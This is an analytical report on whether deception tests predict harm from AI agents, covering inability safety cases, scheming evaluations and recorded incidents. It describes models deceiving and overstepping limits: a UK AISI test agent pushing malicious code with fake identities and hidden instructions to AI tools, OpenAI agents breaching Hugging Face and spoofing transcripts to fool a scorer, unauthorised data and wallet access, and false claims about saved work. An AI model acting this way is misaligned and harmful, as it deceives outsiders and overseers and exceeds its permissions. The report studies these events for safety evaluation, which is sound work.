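The argument depends mostly on the claim about human-level stealth, which is also the hardest to check. The comparison with employees fails if agents produce more work than anyone can review, or work too fast for a person to step in. Human scores on two of the stealth tests came from only five people each. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may mislead and that the human samples are small. They did nothing to guard against models that underperform on purpose, which is a particular problem here because a model with enough stealth could hide that it was doing so.

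Phuong and colleagues deliberately made the tests fairly easy, so failing them is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing them is that it is dangerous. They also limited their conclusion to the models they tested and the immediate successors of those models.

### How later Gemini models scored

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Outside testers found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google did not dispute this finding and accepted that similar situations could occasionally arise in real use. It relied instead on the inability argument, judging severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

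Three months later, the situational awareness half of the argument looked much weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its Deep Think mode, succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. In 2025, the best success rates on those tests had been 1%, 0% and 15%. Google DeepMind still found the model's results on the other tests inconsistent and its stealth similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so the model stayed below the company's alert threshold. If it also passed the three tests its predecessor passed, its total would be six, against the safety case's limit of nine. The safety case would then rest mostly on a handful of stealth tests.

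Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) set a formal threshold for these abilities. A model reaches it when its stealth and situational awareness are good enough that, without additional safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Below the threshold, Google accepts the risk because the model should lack the necessary abilities. Google still uses the inability argument, but it has also written down what it will do when the argument fails.

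### Access

In one of the three tests that Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered, a person has to approve the agent's work every few actions, and the agent can reach its goal only by making these reviews less frequent. The model managed this almost every time. The result shows that an agent may be able to expand the access it was given, but it doesn't mean that the model would escape review in ordinary work.

The company that deploys a model chooses its initial access. It decides whether the model can change data or only read it, which passwords and keys the model holds, which networks it can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. These choices are easier to change than the model's aims, and an evaluator can inspect them directly.

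Still, a system's lack of access prevents damage only if the barriers around it hold, and one configuration error let Claude Mythos 5 reach real companies. In the situational awareness tests, the barrier is weak by design, because the agent has permission to edit the file that restricts it. A deployer can store such settings where the agent has no write permission. The agent would then need to find a real security flaw, so whether the barrier held would depend on its hacking skill. Evaluators should record what the agent could reach with some effort as well as what it has permission to use.

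### What developers and testers argue now

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its findings on each model it has tested. Together with its judgement of o1, they show how its reassurances changed:

| Date | Model | Apollo Research's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| December 2024 | o1 | Catastrophe unlikely, because agentic capability appears insufficient |
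| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the models used for comparison |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the models used for comparison |

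The first four judgements concern what a model can do, while the last two only compare it with other models. In February 2026, between these two sets of judgements, Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than the human comparison group. Apollo does not say that this result caused the change in wording, but such a score would make it hard to call a model incapable of sabotage.

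Comparing a new model with older ones is useful if people have used the older ones widely without disaster. However, small increases in risk can add up. If each of five successive models is 20% riskier than the one before, an evaluator might not call any single increase substantial, yet the fifth model would be about two and a half times as risky as the original.

Phuong and colleagues distinguish two other kinds of safety case for models that can scheme. A control case is an argument that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried, while an alignment case is an argument that it would not try.

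Google's plan for models above its threshold draws on both. Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the models' propensities and abilities as well as its own defences, which may include limits on access, monitoring, audits and alignment training. The plan also covers risky uses inside Google, where a model might help to build its successors. The AI control section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers monitoring and prevention.

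Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) combines three claims: that the company's models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, that they lacked consistent dangerous goals, and that monitoring provided further protection. The company admits that it lacked high confidence in its measurements of the models' abilities. A combined case can still hold if one claim fails, but only if the same weakness does not undermine the others.

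Deception tests become much more important once a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, how often it deceives has almost no bearing on the probability of one. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to rely on safeguards and on evidence that the model won't misuse its abilities. Much of that evidence comes from the same kind of tests that the developer could previously discount.

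### Abilities that improve together

The conditions for serious damage tend to occur together, because a model that reasons better is likely to be better at spotting an opportunity, completing a long plan and understanding how its monitors work. Better reasoning also helps it recognise when it is being tested. When Apollo assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, it found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model so far.

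Treating the abilities needed to cause damage as independent can badly understate the risk. Suppose that to cause damage, a model must find an opportunity, complete its plan and escape detection, and an evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step and a strong one has 90%. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But a weak model would complete all three steps 0.1% of the time and a strong one 73%, so the correct figure is about 36%, nearly three times as high.

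A model's propensity to deceive may or may not rise with these abilities. A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that Gemini 3.1 showed more reasoning related to scheming than 3.0 and 2.5, and asks whether it was worse aligned or just better at recognising opportunities. If it was worse aligned, alignment training might help. If it was just better at recognising opportunities, it would need fewer of them and closer monitoring.

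More capable models could plausibly be safer, because they may understand better what people want and because developers have learned to train against deception. Apollo Research found that more capable models schemed more on average, but there are clear exceptions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, although it still sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements or broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

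Developers also have reason to watch their strongest models most closely, and stronger models are better at monitoring other models. Apollo thought o1 unlikely to cause a catastrophe but still recommended monitoring models' written reasoning for scheming in high-stakes work. However, Taylor and colleagues found that models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down, which makes such monitoring less reliable.

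A lower rate of deception reduces overall risk only if the rate falls faster than the ability to do damage rises. Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, or once in 100,000 tasks. A newer model makes a tenth as many attempts but succeeds in half of them. It causes harm once in 20,000 tasks, five times as often as the older model, even though a test that measured only attempts would show a tenfold improvement.

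### A deceptive chatbot and a mostly honest agent

A system's access can matter more than a very large difference in honesty. For example, an agent that rarely deceives anyone but holds production credentials (the passwords and keys that let it change a company's live systems) could do more damage than a chatbot that often deceives its users but has no tools.

| | Chatbot without tools | Agent with production credentials |
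|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000,000 conversations | 100,000 tasks |
| Rate of deception | 5% | 0.01% |
| Deceptions per year | 50,000 | 10 |
| Share that lead to damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Average damage | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10,000 | $500,000 |

The chatbot deceives 500 times as often per use, but the agent's deceptions cause 50 times as much damage. Someone who ranked the two by their scores on a deception test would wrongly worry more about the chatbot.

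The ranking would change if the chatbot gave advice on higher-stakes matters. Its expected damage would equal the agent's at $10,000 per harmful case. A chatbot can also cause damage through people who have the access it lacks. For example, an engineer who follows its false advice about a live system could damage that system using their own credentials.

How easily a chatbot could do this depends on the kind of influence it needs. In 2024, OpenAI studied whether GPT-4o's voice could shift the political preferences of more than 3,800 people. Conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and the effect had almost disappeared a week later. The hiring test shows that influencing a single decision can be much easier, since Gemini 2.5 Pro misled many people who were working under time pressure. An engineer dealing with an outage is under similar pressure, and one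 hurried decision may be enough to cause the damage.

The agent's owner can reduce the risk more directly by restricting the agent's access. If the agent can change the live database but not its backups, the owner may lose an afternoon's work instead of $500,000 after a bad change. That protection works equally well whether the agent lied, misunderstood its instructions or made an honest mistake.

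## A worked case: a cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave AI agents a difficult hacking exercise and an open internet connection. In a run that lasted more than a day, one agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had set out to measure hacking skill, not honesty, but the agent tried to deceive real people outside the test.

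### The exercise

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to break into, for example to find protected data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs, 43 of them with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure what the models could do at their best, the institute allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Both choices were common in such tests at the time. The institute also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. The institute did not instruct the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it had not thought this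 necessary for models with alignment training.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the scope of the test and took action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

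That percentage is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 decides to do such things. One agent left public messages explaining how other agents working on the same challenge could reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used these messages. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol probably discovered this material. The nine runs were therefore not nine independent decisions, and one agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

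### What Mythos 5 did

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the code site GitHub and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It chose a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software the real target might use. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. It also sent messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions for their AI coding tools.

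A member of the public then warned that the change contained malware. The agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part was an accident, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It also used a second invented user to vouch for the code. The agent wanted this endorsement to look independent, according to the institute's summary of its reasoning, which is reproduced in Willison (2026), a software developer's commentary on the incident.

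The endorsement is hard to explain as an error or a habit because, according to the summary, the agent chose it for its effect on what other people would believe. It is less clear whether the agent was scheming. It was pursuing the goal the institute had set, though by means the institute had not authorised, and the lies in the published accounts were meant for outsiders rather than the testers.

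### From the attempt to possible damage

The institute asked the agent to attack a network, and human attackers routinely trick people to get into one. The task therefore gave the agent a reason to behave like an attacker, but the agent picked the victim and made up the lies itself. Nobody asked it to deceive anyone, and the prompt contained no threat of replacement like the one in Apollo Research's scenarios. The misconfigured prompts only partly explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

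The agent was skilled enough to build a malicious program, create several identities and respond to its critics, but its judgement was much worse. It had the wrong target, so a successful attack would have harmed a stranger without solving the exercise. It also routed traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and this gave it away.

When the AI Security Institute tested the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, it did not penalize the model for setting off security alerts, so it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The July run provided a little of the missing evidence, since real people were watching and the attack failed. But the failure offers little reassurance about later models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most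 difficult cyber range by December 2026.

Of the factors the institute controlled, internet access contributed most to the incident. The agent did not need to break out of its sandbox, because the connection was already open. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

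People stopped the attack before it did any damage that the institute could find. A maintainer refused the code. The member of the public who suspected malware opened it only inside an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed. Risky Bulletin reports that, according to the institute's technical report, the model held back from some more extensive hacking. The institute's security team noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. The institute concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

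The severity of a successful attack is harder to judge. The institute has withheld the project's name, so outsiders can't tell how many people use the software or what they use it for.

### Rerunning the incident with different evidence

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were simulated. If it believed this, the attack may have resulted from a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested this explanation in October.

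When a task produces more text than a model can take in at once, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from each version of the summary, while another model imitated its tools so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

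With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its behavior when it resumed the task did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, including runs in which it only prepared a further step.

This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation. If the attack had depended on a belief that the maintainer was fake, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it rarer. In its September study of a separate incident, Anthropic similarly found that clearer signs of a real target barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous.

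The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, which is reasonable, since an agent that ignores a direct prohibition 12% of the time is unsafe to leave alone with a network connection. But the prohibition stopped the attack in the other 22 runs, while 16 pieces of factual information had not stopped it in any. The original prompts contained no such prohibition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

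### Weak reasons for thinking a person was fake

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was a real person, it often argued that the maintainer was not. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. Most commonly, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument was circular: a legitimate exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved person, so this person had to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was artificial, though 2026 was the actual year.

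All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model carry on. If the model had merely been careless, it should sometimes have made bad arguments for the opposite conclusion too. Weak reasoning ability does not explain the arguments either, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect.

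The model gave most of these arguments in answer to direct questions, so it may have made some of them up only when asked. The researchers found similar inferences in a preliminary look at the written reasoning behind those answers. The arguments are still weaker evidence than the reruns, which compared how the model acted when given different information and so did not rely on its explanations.

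### Similar results in other models

In the reruns, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 did not continue it. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

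The 100 simulated hacking scenarios the institute built after the incident also give information about why models stop. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the most common reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
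| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it ran into or expected practical problems, such as failing to get an account, so it might have done worse in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, but it often suspected an alignment test and might object less reliably when it doesn't. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its text-processing limit before the scenario ended.

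### Anthropic's analysis and METR's review

Anthropic published its assessment on the same day as the institute. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, both teams found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. The teams shared findings throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its model.

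In August, before completing these analyses, Anthropic had blamed both poor operational security and faults in its models for that summer's incidents. It also tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations based partly on the institute's incident, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went as far. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such behaviour, but it does not establish that this happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause.

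An independent review could settle some of these questions. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for that purpose, but METR had published no findings on this incident by early December 2026.

### The dispute over its meaning

Stokel-Walker's August article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quoted two researchers who disagreed about what was most important. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, saw an old problem in machine learning, in which systems achieve the stated goal through shortcuts their designers did not intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. In her view, talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who gave a capable agent the tools and access to cause harm. Willison likewise found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing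 filters.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised when those methods looked useful. Similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, which suggests to him that it is not a quirk of one company's training. Developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to eliminate it but have not managed to. He also said that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

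Mitchell is right about the conditions. A closed connection would have protected everyone outside the institute, and an explicit prohibition would probably have prevented most of the attacks. Her account is less convincing about what the model did once it had good evidence that its target was a real person. A request to hack a simulated network does not cover an attack on someone outside it, and in the October reruns Mythos 5 could recognise this when asked. The July runs alone give little support to Hobbhahn's claim about several developers, because GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions may have depended on material another agent had left behind. The later simulations support the claim much better.

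Their accounts imply different behaviour in ordinary use. If the trouble comes mainly from asking an agent to hack and giving it the means, an agent that books travel or reconciles accounts should rarely do anything similar. If models tend to take any unauthorised route that helps them finish a task, such an agent might deceive a supplier or a colleague when it gets stuck. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. A better test would give agents difficult tasks unrelated to hacking, each with a dishonest way to complete it, and compare the results with what agents do in real work.

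UK AISI considers the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and thinks this alone warrants attention, but it can't say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside tests. When it reported the incident, it had seen no clear sign of similar activity in ordinary use.

### Whether a test could have predicted it

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that Mythos 5 was capable of such serious misconduct. Anthropic explained in its September study that it had never tried a cyber exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within scope. The institute's exercise closely resembled this in the runs with misconfigured prompts. Deception tests built around other situations might not have revealed the problem either.

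In the simulations that the institute built afterwards, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had in July. This is encouraging for people who build such tests, but the institute designed the scenarios with the incident in mind, so the match does not count as a successful prediction. To make one, the institute would have to forecast a new model's behaviour before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. The simulation also measured a more serious act than the July count did, so there is no reason to expect the percentages to agree.

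Most customers don't ask a model to attack a network, and they use it with the filters on. A few work under conditions closer to the test. Anthropic says some partners have access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and in August it was preparing additional rules for them. The July rate is most relevant to these partners, especially if their agents have open internet access and a task they can't complete. The rate is a very weak guide for an office assistant with neither.

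The absence of harm is just as hard to generalise from. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not all independent attempts at a serious attack, but even if they had been, nine failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 30%. The main attempt failed partly because one maintainer looked carefully at a change to the code. To estimate how often such an attack would succeed, an evaluator would need to know how many other maintainers would have approved the change.

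## Checking predictions against recorded incidents

If deception tests predict harm, deception should have contributed to the harms AI systems have already caused. A lie in an incident record doesn't establish this, because an agent may delete a database by mistake and then lie about it, when an honest agent would have done the same damage. For each incident, an evaluator can ask whether the system deceived anyone, whether the deception caused the damage or only covered it up afterwards, and whether the damage would have happened without it.

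### Incidents that users posted online

The largest collection of cases comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, where Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts about misbehaving AI systems. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420.

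Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. To count, a post needed a score of at least 5, which required a transcript or screenshot and meant that an ordinary error was a less plausible explanation. The 895 posts that reached this score described 698 separate incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. None scored 9, the score for unambiguous, serious and clearly covert behaviour.

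The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate, and even a small one would matter here because so few posts qualified. If Opus 4.6 wrongly scored 1 in 500 irrelevant posts at 5 or more, about 365 of the 895 qualifying posts would be false positives.

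In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". This was an attempt to pressure him publicly, so the strongest case in the collection is not a clear example of deception.

Most of the deceptions the researchers found were about work the system had not done. One assistant made up results for a trading strategy it had never tested. Moonshot AI's Kimi pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus. Over several months, xAI's Grok told a user that nonexistent review queues and human teams were handling suggested edits to its encyclopedia. These cases are much more like the false claims about finished work that developers measure in chat than like a model copying its own weights to avoid replacement. The researchers found no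 deliberate underperformance on tests, but posts from ordinary users could hardly have shown any.

Most of the harms were small or easy to reverse, with some exceptions:

- The coding agent Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work.
- Google's Antigravity, told to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs.
- Kiro, a coding agent used inside Amazon's cloud business, deleted and rebuilt an environment and caused a 13-hour outage.
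- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury transferred tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had manipulated it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstanding or poor judgement could explain all four cases. In the last one, the agent was the victim of the manipulation.

In a smaller incident, a false statement did cause the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files when it was only holding them in its working memory. When the user asked, it confirmed twice that they were saved, and the files later disappeared. The user probably would not have lost them if the model had answered honestly.

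The most serious case is a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, which alleges that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs. If the allegation is true, the chatbot contributed to the deaths by influencing what someone believed, without needing any tools or credentials.

### Why the count rose

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of the subject therefore doesn't explain the whole increase. But several other things affect the count:

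incidents found = uses × misbehaviour per use × share that users post × share that the search detects

If people used agents two and a half times as much and became twice as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise fivefold even if the systems behaved the same way. Developers released several new agentic models during those months, and many people began using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. Comparing the count with the volume of discussion does not correct for how many people had given an agent access to their files.

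The study has no figure for total uses, so it can't give a rate of incidents. Its sample is also uneven because people who post on X about AI tend to work in technology, which favours incidents with coding agents, and many employees can't share transcripts from work. Collections based on news reports have different gaps, and the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 cases.

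Users can post only about lies they discover, so the collection also omits every deception that went undetected. This bias is specific to deception, and it probably makes AI systems look less skilled at deceiving than they are.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Developers can see failures that users can't, but until recently they published few of them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it mainly in research publications. The company said this was no longer adequate because misalignment was now affecting people outside the company.

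OpenAI promised a framework for reporting incidents from training, evaluation and deployment. On 16 September it disclosed six incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The framework is voluntary, and some safety researchers doubted that this would be enough.

A month later there were 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one case that the company rated critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model's written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the training process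 may have rewarded the behaviour.

In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to finish a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Forlini's account of these two cases mentions no lie to a person. The most recent case, from 6 October, did involve deception. A model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. The likely victim of such a lie is a developer relying on the evaluation.

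An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay reportedly happened because people notified the government late, not because the agent concealed the breach.

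The 19 cases don't give a rate either, because OpenAI has not said how many comparable tasks its agents attempted. The cluster in May and June may partly reflect where the company's investigators searched after July.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

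The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but they all installed software from the same server. One agent stuck on an impossible task realised it could leave messages on that server by writing them as folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

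Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they calculated.

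At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed actions, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to trick the scorer, not a human. But one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, which could have misled a human reviewer.

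METR's evidence on deception has an unusual weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have spotted any.

Deception is usually a means to some other end, but in this incident the break-in was a means to deception. The break-in relied on leaked credentials and unknown software flaws, so it would have worked even if nobody had been deceived. A test of whether models lie to users would therefore have predicted it poorly, though a test of whether they cheat might have done better. Thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the AI Security Institute had found attempted cheating in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's test runs and 7.8% of Claude Mythos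 Preview's. But an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, so these figures can't show whether a cheating test would have predicted it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in these tasks can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People also missed warnings, such as when an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May.

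### A deleted database in ordinary use

The best-known earlier case happened in ordinary use. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and posting about it on X. By his account, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the attention forced Replit to update its agent.

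The agent may have been lying about the data or mistaken. Either way, the false statement came after the deletion and could not have caused it. But it could still have added to the damage, because Lemkin might have lost recoverable data if he had believed it.

A year later, users reported that the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the deletions to how the model interpreted instructions and permissions, and does not suggest that it deceived anyone first.

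### Deception, capability or access

The table compares ten cases from these sources on the same questions. "None reported" means the published accounts describe no deception, which is weaker than evidence that there was none.

| Case | Did the system deceive anyone? | What did the deception do? | Would the damage have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' work and photographs deleted | None reported | Nothing | Yes |
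| Amazon outage | None reported | Nothing | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency treasury | No, someone manipulated the agent | Nothing | Yes |
| Hospital bed data | None reported | Nothing | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | None reported | Nothing | Yes |
| Medicare portal | None reported | Nothing | Yes |
| Replit database | Possibly, about recovering the data | Came afterwards | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Agents altered some records to fool a scorer | Gave the agents a motive | The method did not depend on it, but the motive did |
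| Files never saved | Yes, unless the model was mistaken | Caused the loss | Probably not |
| Murder-suicide (alleged) | Possibly, by validating false beliefs | May have contributed | Unknown |

In seven of the ten cases, the damage did not depend on deception. In the UK institute's incident, the agent relied on deceiving people but did no damage that investigators could find. These records give little support to the idea that how often an agent lies predicts how much it will destroy or steal.

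In every case except the last, the agent could change files, move money or reach a network. Such access is necessary for this kind of damage almost by definition, since an agent can't delete a database that it can't reach. But the records leave out the many agents that had similar access and caused no trouble, so they can't show how well access predicts which agents cause damage, or whether it is a better predictor than deception in tests.

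Agentic capability matters more in some cases than in others. Deleting a database takes one command, so a mediocre agent with the right password can do it. To break into Hugging Face, the agents had to find unknown flaws and combine them to get access that nobody had given them.

The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured is more informative than any individual case, because it comes from comparing behaviour on the same tasks under different conditions. It suggests that an evaluator should look first at an agent's access, instructions and safeguards, then at its capability, and only then at how often it deceives people. That order is reasonable for agents that can destroy or steal things, but not for a chatbot that advises vulnerable people, where the main danger is what the user comes to believe. Deception may also be more important than the table suggests, because successful deceptions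 are missing from the records.

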